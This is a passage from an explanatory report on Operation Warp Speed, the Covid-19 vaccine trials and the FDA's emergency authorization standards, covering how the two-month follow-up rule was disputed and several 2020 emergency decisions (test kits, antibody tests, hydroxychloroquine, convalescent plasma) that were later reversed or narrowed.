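| Large-scale manufacturing | 15 months | Began during the trials | Up to 15 months |
| Distribution | 6 months | Planned during the trials | Up to 6 months |
| FDA review | 12 months, not added to the chart's total | 19 days | 11 months |

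Moderna's vaccine was authorized just over 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, about 62 months less than the typical schedule. This comparison slightly overstates the time saved, because the chart's 73 months run to the end of distribution and most Americans were still waiting for a dose in December 2020. By 27 March 2021, more than 14 months after the sequence was published, the government had distributed about 181 million of the intended 300 million doses.

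Dividing the saving among its causes is harder. Science News compared the Covid-19 vaccines with earlier products and estimated that three changes saved 1,437 days, or almost four years. The table combines its figures with those from other sources.

| Source of speed | Rough time saved | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Fast recruitment of volunteers | Up to 24 months | Science News' comparison with a trial of an mRNA rabies vaccine |
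| High infection rates | 14 months | Science News' comparison with trials of the HPV vaccine |
| Faster FDA review | 9 to 11 months | Science News and the Pentagon's chart |
| Shorter pause between phases 2 and 3 | About 5 months | One company's account to the GAO |
| At-risk manufacturing | 3 to 15 months | An assumption in an economic model; the Pentagon's chart |
| Priority supplies | At most 3 to 11 weeks per item | The delays reported at one plant |
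| Advance purchases | No separate estimate | They made the early spending by companies possible |

These figures can't be added together because they overlap. A month saved on the factory makes no difference if the trial is still running. Some of the comparisons are also weak. The rabies trial took 813 days to enrol 101 people, but it tested an early version of a little-known technology, with no pandemic to bring in volunteers. (Subtracting Pfizer's 16 weeks from 813 days gives about 700 days, slightly less than the 730 that Science News reports.) The FDA estimate compares an ordinary ten-month drug review with an emergency authorization, so some of the nine months saved came from a lowered standard. The published records do not show how many.

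### What the programme inherited

Much of the speed came from work finished before 2020. Researchers studying two earlier coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS, had identified the spike protein as a good target and shown how to hold it in a stable shape. HIV vaccine research had helped produce delivery systems into which scientists could insert the genetic instructions for a new virus. Patisiran, a drug for a rare inherited disease, already used fat bubbles similar to those that carry mRNA into cells, and it had taken six years to go from first human tests to approval.

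The companies also started work before the programme did. According to *Operation Warp Speed* (2020), a sceptical timeline from Mother Jones, Moderna began designing its vaccine on 14 January 2020, four days after China released the virus's genome, and BioNTech began on 26 January. Moderna injected its first volunteers two months before the White House announced Operation Warp Speed.

The rapid spread of the coronavirus also saved time. A vaccine trial cannot show protection until enough people in the placebo group have fallen ill. Trials of the HPV vaccine, against a sexually transmitted virus, took about 529 days to reach that point, while Pfizer's coronavirus vaccine trial had initial results in 105 days. Some of the difference arose because Pfizer's trial reported at a lower infection rate in the placebo group (2.4% against 3.8%). Government funding could not have created the advantage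 of a fast-spreading virus, and a programme against a rarer disease would not have it.

Pfizer's case makes it hard to tell how much the programme sped up development. Pfizer received no federal development money, yet its vaccine was the first to be authorized, a week before Moderna's. The government's order may still have influenced the company's decisions, since it was signed five days before phase 3 began, but Pfizer could afford to take the risk itself. Moderna was much smaller and might not have been able to raise enough money for a large trial and a large factory at the same time. The programme probably did more to increase the supply of doses and the number of vaccines that completed trials than to bring forward the first authorization.

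### Money put at risk and evidence given up

In *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe*, a Defense Department article, Simunaci quotes Slaoui as saying that his team had worked out which parts of the process it could accelerate and which it should not. The distinction holds up well for the most expensive parts. Building a factory early does not change the results of a trial, and if the vaccine fails, the government loses the cost of the factory, which it can estimate in advance. D'Souza and colleagues argue that in a crisis it is much worse to spend too little than too much, since saving a billion dollars could lead to a trillion dollars of harm. Their argument supports spending freely but not dropping a test, because the harm that the test would have revealed has no known limit.

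The money sometimes paid for more evidence than usual. The phase 3 trials were meant to enroll about 30,000 volunteers each, roughly ten times the usual maximum of 3,000. Safety checks could also stop a trial despite the deadline. AstraZeneca paused its trials on 8 September 2020 after a British participant fell ill, and the American trial did not resume until 23 October, after the FDA and an independent board had examined the safety data.

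Some evidence was missing or arrived late. At least half of the companies began human trials before finishing certain animal studies, and some relied instead on results from other vaccines that used the same technology. One company had more than ten earlier toxicology studies and decided it did not need new ones specific to Covid-19. The earlier studies support a reasonable inference about the delivery system, but they are weaker evidence about the new vaccine than a direct test would be. The GAO, which collected these details, did not assess whether the companies had met the legal criteria for authorization.

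Another company skipped finding the smallest effective dose. It chose a dose that people tolerated and that was likely to work, accepting that it might be more than they needed. This shortcut may have done harm later, when doses were scarce. D'Souza and colleagues cite simulations in which giving more people a fraction of a dose would have saved lives, even if the smaller doses were considerably less effective.

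The largest gap was in follow-up, which typically lasts at least six months in an application for full approval but lasted about two months for the December authorizations. This difference came from the FDA's lowered standard, so spending on factories could not have made up for it.

### Failed vaccines and a contaminated factory

Sanofi and GSK received one of the largest awards but had not begun phase 3 when the first three vaccines were in use. Merck abandoned a candidate, which had federal support outside the programme, in January 2021 because it did not work well enough. Funding several vaccines at once is meant to allow for such delays and failures. Four of the programme's six vaccines eventually received permission for use in the United States, far more than historical success rates would suggest.

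Emergent BioSolutions, a contract manufacturer with a plant in Baltimore, had more serious trouble. The government enlisted it in June 2020 to make Covid-19 vaccines, and in March 2021 it came to light that the plant had cross-contaminated doses. A later investigation by staff of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis and the House oversight committee, both then led by Democrats, found that poor quality control had led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses. It also found that the government had awarded the contract despite the company's history of serious deficiencies. In August 2022 the Select Subcommittee added another 135 million doses to the count, for a total of about 525 million, well above the 300 million that Operation Warp Speed set out to deliver.

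According to the investigators, Emergent's executives failed to fix problems that the FDA had pointed out and tried to hide deficiencies from inspectors. The company replied that the report contained "nothing new" and that it had been "open and forthcoming" with the FDA and Congress, as 13News Now, a local television station, reported. KFF Health News' *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds* reported that no contaminated doses reached the public. The ordinary checks on each batch therefore worked, and the losses were in money and supply.

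The episode also exposed a weakness in the portfolio. Emergent made the active ingredient for both viral-vector vaccines, Janssen's and AstraZeneca's. In March 2021 its plant was the only American one making AstraZeneca's, and Janssen's second supplier had not yet started. The programme had diversified across technologies and companies but left two of the six vaccines dependent on one factory with a poor record. The model that D'Souza and colleagues use to justify the portfolio covers whether vaccines work, so it would not have revealed this dependence.

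### Opaque contracts and bypassed advice

The government moved quickly partly by using "other transaction agreements", flexible contracts that are exempt from many federal procurement requirements. GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021) found that three departments had committed at least $12.5 billion to the pandemic response through these agreements by March 2021. The Pentagon awarded $7.2 billion to members of consortia, groups of contractors organized around a technology or field. Agencies told GAO that they used the agreements largely for speed. GAO recommended that they report the awards more accurately.

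The public broadcaster WGCU (2021) reported that funding for factories was lumped together with funding for research and bulk purchases, so outsiders could not easily tell how much was spent on manufacturing alone. Official accounts also conflict over which companies received federal money for development. The GAO found that every company except Pfizer received some, while the Congressional Research Service lists Novavax and AstraZeneca as having only sold doses.

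Amanda Arnold, who interviewed senior officials for a dissertation, makes the broadest criticism in *Rules for Operating at Warp Speed* (2022), an essay in the journal Issues in Science and Technology. The programme gave no formal role to the Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise, the body Congress had created to coordinate the federal response to biological threats. A few people at the top made decisions quickly, instead of following the government's usual practice of seeking consensus from advisory committees and having experts compare proposals through systematic merit review. One defense official told Arnold that "the magic combination" had been putting an industry executive and a logistician in charge instead of health experts.

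Arnold accepts that flexible contracts were probably appropriate in 2020 and that the normal system is too slow for a major crisis, but worries that governments might come to see transparency and deliberation as disposable if they keep responding to crises as they did then. Arnold would rather change the law on advisory committees so that they can work fast in an emergency, and write purchasing rules that suit both ordinary times and crises.

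This criticism concerns how officials chose and paid for vaccines, not how the FDA authorized them, and many federal scientific committees continued to meet. But choosing candidates without merit review affects safety as well as fairness, because an outside panel might have asked harder questions about Emergent.

### When the model can be reused

Politicians and researchers have since called for similar programmes in other fields, AI among them. D'Souza and colleagues think that a problem should meet five conditions:

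1. It is important enough for the government to make it a top national priority.
2. It is urgent, with losses that mount from week to week.
3. It needs an unusual degree of coordination between agencies and companies.
4. It has a well-defined technological goal, and the basic science is already in place.
5. The commercial market will not solve it, or not soon enough.

Some historical evidence supports the fourth condition. During the Second World War, an American commission produced a licensed flu vaccine in less than two years, building on research from the 1930s, but crash programmes against anthrax and other less understood germs failed. By the authors' test, Alzheimer's disease is a poor candidate because the science is immature and a successful drug would already be very profitable, while carbon removal is a better one because it has a measurable target and almost no natural buyers.

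Operation Warp Speed also supported Covid-19 treatments and tests, using many of the same methods but with smaller budgets and looser coordination. The results were mixed. For example, it backed early production of antibody treatments, but these soon became less effective as the virus evolved. The mixed results fit the view that the vaccine programme needed its unusual funding and central control, though treatments may have been a harder problem.

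The Federation of American Scientists reached similar conclusions after bringing together programme leaders, manufacturers and researchers in November 2022. *The COVID Emergency is Almost Over* (Robertson, 2023) summarizes the five mechanisms the Federation recommends: a leadership team drawn from several agencies, coordination between government and industry, the use of idle private labour and manufacturing capacity, guaranteed demand for the product, and a diverse set of projects with backups. The Federation also suggests a minimum level of technical maturity, 5 on a government scale from 1 for basic research to 9 for products in use. D'Souza and colleagues estimate that mRNA vaccines were already at 6 or 7 when the pandemic began.

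The agreement between these two lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Institute for Progress helped organize the Federation's meeting and both groups relied on people who had run the programme. Both groups were also explaining a single success, which makes it hard to tell which of its features mattered.

Both groups doubt that many problems justify the full Operation Warp Speed approach. D'Souza and colleagues add that such programmes are hard to sustain, because agencies and companies will accept exceptions to their normal procedures only for a short time. After Slaoui left in February 2021, the operation soon became more like an ordinary bureaucracy and struggled to organize vaccines against new variants.

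## What the vaccine trials measured and what they could not

Federal money helped the Covid-19 vaccine trials start early and enroll many volunteers, but each trial still had to run until enough of them fell ill. The Pfizer/BioNTech and Moderna phase 3 trials reached that point first. They showed very clearly whether the vaccines prevented symptomatic Covid-19 over a few months, but provided much less information about how long protection would last and almost none about very rare harms.

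### How the trials measured protection

Both companies randomly assigned half of their volunteers to the vaccine and half to a placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the staff who assessed them knew who had received the vaccine. This blinding matters because people who know they have had a vaccine may take more risks or report their symptoms differently.

| | Pfizer/BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
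| Volunteers randomly assigned | 43,548 | 30,420 |
| Start of the main count | 7 days after second dose | 14 days after second dose |
| Covid-19 cases, vaccine group | 8 | 11 |
| Covid-19 cases, placebo group | 162 | 185 |
| Efficacy (95% interval) | 95.0% (90.3 to 97.6) | 94.1% (89.3 to 96.8) |
| Severe cases, vaccine against placebo | 1 against 9, from the first dose | 0 against 30 |
| Serious adverse events, vaccine against placebo | 0.6% against 0.5% | 1.0% against 1.0% |

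Moderna's case counts come from the trial report, *Efficacy and safety of the mRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 vaccine*. Its figures on severe cases and adverse events come from a review, *COVID-19 vaccines for patients with cancer*.

Efficacy is the percentage by which a vaccine lowers the rate of disease:

efficacy = 100 × (1 − rate in the vaccine group ÷ rate in the placebo group)

Researchers calculate each group's rate by dividing its cases by the total time they followed its volunteers, measured in person-years. Two people followed for six months each make one person-year. Pfizer's vaccine group had 8 cases in 2,214 person-years, or 3.6 per 1,000. Its placebo group had 162 cases in 2,222 person-years, or 72.9 per 1,000. Dividing 3.6 by 72.9 gives about 0.05, so the efficacy was 95%. This means that vaccinated volunteers fell ill at about a twentieth of the placebo group's rate, not that 5% of them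 fell ill.

The precision of this estimate depends mostly on the number of cases. More than 36,000 people contributed to Pfizer's result, but only 170 of them fell ill, and dividing those cases by age leaves very small numbers. Among volunteers aged 75 or older, there were five cases in the placebo group and none in the vaccine group. The estimated efficacy was therefore 100%, but the 95% interval runs from −13% to 100%, so the results from this age group alone could not show that the vaccine worked. The result for everyone aged 65 or older was much firmer, with 19 cases in the placebo group and one in the vaccine group.

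Pfizer's main count included only people who had symptoms and a positive test, so the trial could not yet show whether the vaccine also prevented infections without symptoms. The first report also did not cover pregnant women or younger adolescents, and the company had not yet begun its planned studies of children under 12.

### The standards of June and October 2020

The FDA published its standard for full approval of a Covid-19 vaccine in June 2020 and reprinted it that October in *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19*, a briefing document for its outside advisers. The vaccine had to show an efficacy of at least 50% in a placebo-controlled trial, and the lower end of the confidence interval had to be above 30%. The second condition guards against a lucky result in a small number of cases. With two groups of equal size, a vaccine with a measured efficacy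 of exactly 50% would need roughly 150 cases in total to meet that condition. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines passed easily, with lower ends of about 90%.

*Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) set out in October what the agency wanted for an EUA. The main concession was to require less time. The agency kept the same efficacy threshold and asked for at least one well-designed phase 3 trial that showed safety and efficacy "in a clear and compelling manner".

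| | EUA for a Covid-19 vaccine | Full approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Efficacy** | At least 50%, with the lower end above 30% | The same |
| **Safety follow-up** | Median of at least two months after the last dose | At least six months for serious events |
| **Number of vaccinated people** | Well over 3,000, followed for at least a month | Typically at least 3,000 |
| **Manufacturing** | Usually three qualifying batches per plant; FDA checks each site with whatever tools and records it has | Detailed manufacturing data and, generally, an inspection before approval |
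| **After release** | Active safety monitoring; placebo-controlled trial continues as long as feasible | Routine safety reporting; FDA may require further studies |

The difference in factory inspections was smaller than it looks, because the June guidance allowed the FDA to rely on records in place of some visits during the pandemic. The difference in follow-up was more substantial. According to slides the FDA presented in October, longer follow-up after a successful result would show how well a vaccine prevented the most severe disease and whether new risks appeared as immunity faded.

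One of those risks was enhanced respiratory disease, in which a vaccine makes a later infection worse. This had happened in infants given an early vaccine against RSV, a common lung virus, and researchers had seen similar reactions in animals given experimental SARS and MERS vaccines. The FDA therefore wanted about five or more severe Covid-19 cases in the placebo group before it would consider an EUA, so that it could check whether severe cases were more common among vaccinated people. In both trials, the great majority of severe cases were in the placebo group, which was reassuring about the first few months after vaccination.

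Krause and Gruber (2020), who worked in the FDA's vaccine office, explained the choice of a two-month median follow-up in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. Harms with a plausible link to a vaccine generally begin within six weeks, so two months leaves time to notice and examine them. The body's first antibodies peak within about a month, so a vaccine might look excellent at first and then protect less well. Cases in the second month give an early warning of this decline.

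The two-month rule was a judgement about how much uncertainty a pandemic justified. Krause and Gruber called two months the shortest period that could give some confidence in lasting protection, but acknowledged an argument for waiting longer, since some of the vaccines used technologies that no licensed vaccine had used. The World Health Organization had just proposed three months of efficacy data for its own emergency listing, and trials of the shingles vaccine Shingrix had followed volunteers for a median of more than three years.

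### The dispute over the two-month rule

The rule also made an authorization before the presidential election on 3 November 2020 very unlikely. Pfizer's trial began on 27 July, with doses three weeks apart, so even its first volunteers could not complete two months of follow-up before mid-October. It would take until well after that for half of the volunteers to complete it.

People working on the vaccines were already worried about pressure for an early decision. Russia had approved a vaccine in August without phase 3 results. That month Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre responsible for vaccines, promised to resign if the administration approved one before it was shown to be safe and effective (Levine and Taylor, 2020). On 8 September the chief executives of nine companies, including the makers of all six Warp Speed vaccines, promised to apply for approval or an EUA only after a phase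 3 trial had shown their vaccine to be safe and effective (Dyer, 2020).

The FDA then asked the White House to clear its EUA guidance for publication. A 2019 executive order had given the White House power over even non-binding documents like this one. On 23 September, President Trump told reporters, "We may or may not approve it," and suggested that the guidance was a political move, The New York Times reported in *White House blocks new coronavirus vaccine guidelines*. FDA officials sent a further justification, but the White House did not change its position. On 5 October, a senior official said the White House saw "no clinical or medical reason" for the additional requirement, the Los Angeles Times reported in *White House nixes tougher FDA guidelines on vaccine approval* (2020).

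The FDA could also share the standard with its outside advisory committee, hoping the committee would enforce it whatever the White House did, according to KFF Health News' *White House Stops FDA From Issuing High Vaccine Safety Standards For EUA*. On 6 October the agency posted the committee's briefing papers online, with its advice to companies in an appendix. *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020), from RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that the agency issued the guidance itself a few hours later. The White House had cleared it that afternoon, which surprised senior FDA officials, according to Zimmer and Weiland (2020) in The New York Times.

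Two unnamed administration officials said that nobody had blocked the guidance and that it had simply completed its review, according to GBH's *FDA releases long-awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020). In 2022 the Democratic-led Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis concluded that the White House had blocked the guidance for several weeks because of its effect on timing. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that Stephen Hahn, FDA commissioner in 2020, told the panel he had fully supported his scientists' guidance and objected to changing it. The panel's account fits Trump's remark and the official's statement of 5 October better than the claim of a routine review does.

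### What held the standard in place

The guidance was not legally binding, so the FDA could have accepted less than it asked for. Because the FDA authorizes products on the health secretary's behalf, its scientists also had limited legal protection from a determined administration.

Other things made the rule hard to abandon. The FDA had already explained its standard to the companies, so the White House was mainly keeping it from the public. The agency had also promised to hold an open advisory meeting before authorizing any vaccine, and outside experts there could see how long the volunteers had been followed. Marks's threat to resign made it politically riskier to overrule the staff.

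The companies had their own reasons to wait. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, which represents vaccine makers, asked the administration to publish the guidance, partly to "strengthen public confidence", according to Roll Call's *FDA releases high coronavirus vaccine standards despite White House resistance* (2020). Moderna had agreed to wait until at least late November, according to Fierce Pharma's *After White House seeks to block tougher COVID-19 vaccine guidelines, FDA releases them* (2020). Since the PREP Act protected manufacturers from most lawsuits, their caution probably had more to do with reputation. A company with other medicines to sell had a lot to lose if people distrusted its vaccine. The companies could also choose when to seek authorization, because the FDA could not authorize a vaccine unless its maker applied.

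Pfizer's first results came on about 9 November, 105 days into its trial, so no company had a successful result to submit before the election. The length of the FDA's review implies that Pfizer applied on about 20 November. On those dates, waiting for the safety data the rule required delayed the application by 11 days at most. The delay could be longer if the rule led Pfizer to schedule its first analysis later, as the FDA's guidance encouraged companies to do. Even so, the rule seems to have delayed the application by weeks rather than months. Officials might have found the rule much harder to defend if a company had already had a successful result in September.

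### Harms too rare for a trial to find

For detecting very rare harms, the size of the vaccine trials mattered more than the two months of follow-up behind the EUAs. If a vaccine harms a fraction *p* of recipients, the chance that a trial with *n* vaccinated volunteers includes no cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So if researchers see no cases among *n* people, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

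| Vaccinated volunteers | Highest rate compatible with seeing no cases | Chance of seeing at least one case of a 1-in-100,000 harm |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3% |
| 20,000 | About 1 in 6,700 | 18% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 95% |

The group size in the first row is roughly the minimum the FDA normally expects before it approves a vaccine, and the second is close to the size of Pfizer's vaccine group. The Covid-19 trials were therefore better at finding rare harms than many ordinary vaccine trials, but they would still have missed a harm that affects 1 in 100,000 people about four times out of five.

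Even when a trial records an illness after vaccination, the vaccine may not have caused it, because most illnesses also occur without a vaccine. In Moderna's trial, three people in the vaccine group and one in the placebo group developed Bell's palsy, a weakness of the facial muscles. If the vaccine had no effect, four cases would still split at least this unevenly more than 60% of the time. Researchers need many more cases, and a good estimate of the normal rate, to tell a real risk from a coincidence.

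Four more months of follow-up would have done little to reveal rare harms that begin soon after a dose. The vaccine group would still have had the same 20,000 people, and any harm that begins within six weeks of a dose would already have appeared among them. A longer trial helps detect harms that start late and measure how protection fades. Detecting a rare harm that starts quickly requires more vaccinated people, which in practice means monitoring after release. A trial of normal length would therefore probably also have missed the rare harms that came to light in 2021.

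### What early authorization cost in knowledge

A placebo group is the best way to learn about slow effects, because the vaccinated and placebo groups differ only in what they received. The June guidance recommended that companies monitor volunteers for Covid-19 for as long as feasible, ideally one to two years, and Pfizer planned to follow its volunteers for two years. But once a vaccine is available and known to work, it is hard to ask the placebo group to go without it to preserve the comparison.

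The FDA foresaw that volunteers might leave the trials to get an authorized vaccine. In its October guidance, it asked companies how they would deal with this and said that an EUA was not in itself a reason to end blinded follow-up. Krause and Gruber warned that vaccinating the placebo group immediately could put full approval at risk, and that researchers also needed placebo groups to test other vaccines that might turn out to be better. Pfizer's investigators replied, in effect, that they could not keep the placebo group unvaccinated for two years, for ethical and practical reasons.

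After authorization, Moderna changed its trial protocol to add an open-label phase, in which volunteers know what they are getting (El Sahly, Baden and Essink, 2021, *Efficacy of the mRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 vaccine at completion of blinded phase*). The review *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* concluded that vaccinating the placebo groups made a long-term double-blind study of immunity impossible.

The trials still produced useful data before the comparison ended. El Sahly and colleagues found that the Moderna vaccine's protection held for more than five months. Pfizer's later report, *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* (2021), filled part of the gap left by the two-month rule. Once the trial comparison ended, researchers had to compare people who had chosen vaccination with those who had not, or people vaccinated at different times. These groups can differ in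 age, health and behaviour, so it is harder to tell whether a change in illness comes from fading immunity, a new variant or the way people live.

Full approval would have created the same pressure to vaccinate the placebo group, but the EUA created it some months earlier. The placebo comparison was lost partly because the vaccine worked so well. Authorization based on a weaker early result would have been worse, because the FDA would have given up the comparison while it still needed it to find out whether the vaccine was worth using. The FDA's insistence on a clear phase 3 result before authorization did a good deal to limit the harm from losing the comparison.

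### The case for challenge trials

In a human challenge trial, researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately expose them to the virus, so they do not have to wait for people to catch it by chance. If researchers vaccinated 50 people, gave 50 others a placebo, and exposed everyone to a dose that infects half of unvaccinated people, they would expect about 25 infections in the placebo group and, with a vaccine of 95% efficacy, only one or two in the vaccinated group. The answer might come within weeks, whereas Pfizer needed tens of thousands of people to observe 170 cases.

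The ethical argument for such trials rests on informed consent and the harm caused by delay. Societies already let healthy people accept some danger to help others, for example by donating a kidney. If an earlier vaccine would save thousands of lives, it seems odd to forbid an informed adult from taking a risk to bring it about.

The main objection to challenge trials in 2020 was that nobody could describe the risk well. Doctors had no reliable cure for Covid-19 and knew little about its long-term effects. Researchers could reduce the danger by accepting only young, healthy volunteers, but the results might then not apply to older people, who needed the vaccine most. They also had to develop a suitable strain and dose of the virus first. In June 2020 the FDA noted that no challenge model existed for this coronavirus. It would consider challenge trials if ordinary efficacy trials became impossible,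 provided that researchers could resolve the ethical, scientific and practical problems.

A small challenge trial also provides very little evidence about safety. If none of 50 vaccinated people suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 17, by the rule of three. The FDA would probably still have wanted two months of follow-up on thousands of vaccinated volunteers. Pfizer's ordinary trial supplied that and the efficacy result in under four months because the virus was spreading so fast. Challenge trials would have been more useful against a slow-spreading disease, or later in the pandemic, when an effective vaccine had made it hard to keep anyone on a placebo.

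## Emergency decisions that went wrong or were reversed

The FDA required a clear phase 3 result before authorizing a Covid-19 vaccine. It accepted much weaker evidence for some of the tests and treatments it allowed into use in 2020, and later had to reverse or narrow several of those decisions. Governments had made similar mistakes with vaccines in 1955 and 1976, and during the pandemic Russia, China and India let people receive vaccines before phase 3 trials had shown whether they worked. In each case it helps to know what pressure officials faced, what evidence they had, what they decided, how it turned out and how long a correction took.

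### Virus tests held up in February 2020

For most of February 2020, the CDC's coronavirus test was the only one authorized in the United States. The FDA authorized it on 4 February, a day after receiving the complete application, and expected it to meet the country's early needs. By 12 February, 26 public health laboratories had found that part of the test did not work, according to *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a report by the federal health department's inspector general.

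The CDC had made the kit in a hurry. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) describes a research laboratory of two or three scientists whose leader asked for about 20 more staff and got about 13, some of them part-time. Under pressure to finish, this laboratory insisted that another CDC laboratory make the test's chemicals and a supply of viral material at the same time. The second laboratory normally kept these jobs apart because stray viral material can cause false positives. The CDC then shipped kits before finishing quality control. An FDA official who inspected the laboratories blamed contamination during manufacturing, but the CDC's own inquiry did not determine the cause.

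Other laboratories could not step in without FDA authorization. Many hospitals, universities and commercial laboratories can develop tests for their own use, and for decades the FDA had mostly not regulated such tests. Gibbs and Javitt (2021) point out in *A Test of the Emergency (Use Authorization) System* that this was still true during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. In 2020 the FDA required an EUA for each test, so the emergency made the rules stricter for these laboratories. Gibbs and Javitt are lawyers who represent test makers, but Sachs, Ouellette and colleagues agree in *Innovation Law and COVID-19* that the requirement slowed testing while the virus spread largely undetected.

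The FDA assumed that dozens of public health laboratories were running the CDC's test until 21 February, when the CDC told it that only seven were. Three days later the laboratories' association asked the FDA to let the laboratories use their own tests. The FDA at first refused, but on 29 February it let qualified laboratories start testing once they had checked their own tests and notified the agency, provided they applied for an EUA within 15 business days. By 11 May, 245 laboratories had started testing this way.

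Many of the new tests had problems. Of the seven laboratories that signed up in the first week, one withdrew its test because of contamination, and three others had faults in the design of their tests or in the studies validating them. The FDA later examined 125 applications from laboratories and found such faults in 82. Gibbs and Javitt object that a "fault" can mean missing paperwork, so the figure does not mean that two-thirds of the tests gave poor results. The FDA had also lowered its standard because patient samples were scarce, authorizing 59 tests that developers had checked on "contrived" samples, made by adding material such as inactivated virus to human specimens.

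The FDA could still be rigid. In May 2020 it stopped a Seattle study in which people collected their own samples at home, because the study had no EUA. The researchers had applied for one weeks earlier and had already run about 8,500 tests, which found dozens of undiagnosed cases.

### Antibody tests sold without review

In March 2020 researchers wanted antibody tests to find out how far the virus had spread, and the FDA wanted its overworked reviewers to focus on tests for current infections. On 16 March it waived review of most antibody tests and let developers validate their own. The agency tried to limit the risk by restricting the tests to laboratories qualified for complex work and requiring a statement that the FDA had not reviewed them.

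By the end of April, companies were selling 164 of these tests under the waiver. Some tests performed badly, and some sellers falsely claimed that their tests were FDA-approved or could diagnose Covid-19. Two FDA officials wrote, in an article summarized by MedTech Dive, that public officials made these problems worse by promoting the tests as a way to reopen the economy.

Even a fairly good antibody test can mislead when few people have had the disease. Suppose 50 people in a group of 1,000 have been infected, and a test detects 90% of past infections but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It will give 45 correct positive results and about 48 false ones. More than half the people told they have antibodies will not have them, and some may take risks because they think they are immune.

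On 4 May, seven weeks after the waiver, the FDA told commercial manufacturers to apply for an EUA within 10 business days or stop distributing their tests. By then the National Cancer Institute had begun evaluating the tests itself, using 30 blood samples with antibodies and 80 without. The HHS Office of Inspector General reports that two-thirds of the applications for the tests the institute evaluated lacked adequate performance data.

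FDA officials Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel wrote in the New England Journal of Medicine that the agency's March 2020 policy on antibody tests "was flawed" and that they would not repeat it. Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA's Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021) reprints much of their article. By February 2021 the agency had removed 225 tests from its public list and placed 88 companies on an import alert, but nobody counted how many people had received wrong results.

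### Hydroxychloroquine

In March 2020 doctors had no proven treatment for Covid-19. Many were already prescribing the related malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, and President Trump was repeatedly promoting hydroxychloroquine. On 28 March the FDA authorized both drugs for hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial. It relied on laboratory studies, a brief Chinese report on 100 patients and a non-randomised French study of 20 patients. The drugs' long safety record also counted in their favour, although doctors knew they could disturb the heart's rhythm.

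Some of the reasoning behind the authorization was wrong from the start. Laboratory studies suggested that safe doses would stop the virus because the drugs build up in the lungs. FDA pharmacologists later pointed out that the studies had measured the drug in the fluid around cells, whereas much of the drug in the lungs is inside cells. When compared on the same basis, the authorized doses were far too weak, and doses strong enough to work would have been toxic. A more careful review in March could have found this error without a new trial.

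The decisive evidence came from RECOVERY, a large British trial that randomly assigned hospital patients to one of several treatments or to usual care. Of the 1,542 patients given hydroxychloroquine, 25.7% died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of the 3,132 given usual care. The difference could have been due to chance, but the result ruled out any worthwhile benefit. The investigators announced the result on 5 June, and the FDA revoked the authorization ten days later, 79 days after granting it.

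The United States learned almost nothing from its use of the drug. The national stockpile had sent out about 2.4 million courses of treatment by late May. Health workers were supposed to report what happened to each patient, but the government had received reports on only 1,763. About 32% of those patients had died, but without a comparison group it is hard to tell whether the drug affected that rate.

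The harm is just as hard to measure. By early May the FDA had found 109 reports of serious heart problems in Covid-19 patients taking either drug, 25 of them fatal. Most of these patients were also taking another medicine that affects heart rhythm, and few of the reports mentioned the EUA. After the revocation, hydroxychloroquine stayed on the market as an approved drug for other diseases, and doctors could still prescribe it.

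### Convalescent plasma

Convalescent plasma, the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from a disease, contains their antibodies. In April 2020 the FDA set up a national programme that let patients receive it outside clinical trials. More than 70,000 had done so by August. Patients understandably preferred guaranteed plasma to the chance of a placebo, so American trials struggled to recruit, as Sachs and colleagues describe.

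The FDA authorized convalescent plasma on 23 August, the day before the Republican convention. *FDA commissioner defends authorization of convalescent plasma* (Hoffman and Fox, 2020) reports that Trump had accused the agency's staff of delaying treatments for political reasons and said at the announcement that "we broke the logjam". FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn denied that anyone had pressured the agency.

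The main evidence came from the treatment programme, which had no untreated comparison group. Patients who received plasma earlier, or plasma with more antibodies, did better than other plasma patients. Hahn mistook a relative reduction in deaths for an absolute one and told the public that plasma would save 35 of every 100 patients. CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, reported that scientists using the same data put the benefit at 3.2 people in 100, from death rates of 11.9% and 8.7%. Those rates give a relative reduction of about 27%, so the 35% probably came from a different comparison. Even the smaller figure came from comparing plasma patients with each other, so it could not show that plasma was better than no plasma.

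Hahn apologized within two days for overstating the effect of plasma, calling the criticism "entirely justified" (Reichmann and Perrone, 2020). The FDA's formal letter justifying the authorization did not include the 35% figure (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2020). The mistake was therefore in what leaders told the public, but doctors and patients were much more likely to hear the briefing than to read the letter.

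The FDA took more than five months to correct its authorization of convalescent plasma, narrowing it in February 2021 after reviewing new trials. RECOVERY's analysis of 10,406 randomly assigned patients found no significant difference in deaths between those who received plasma and those who did not. In an Argentine trial of 160 older people treated within three days of their first symptoms, 16% of those given plasma rich in antibodies developed severe breathing problems, compared with 31% of those given a placebo. Villa's *Clinical Memorandum*, an FDA review of these trials, recommended ending the use of plasma with few antibodies and giving the rest early in the illness.

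The FDA eventually gave convalescent plasma full approval in December 2024 for patients with weakened immune systems, and revoked the EUA in August 2025 because the approved product could meet the need. The original authorization was much too broad, and earlier trials might have identified the right patients years sooner.

### The Cutter polio vaccine of 1955

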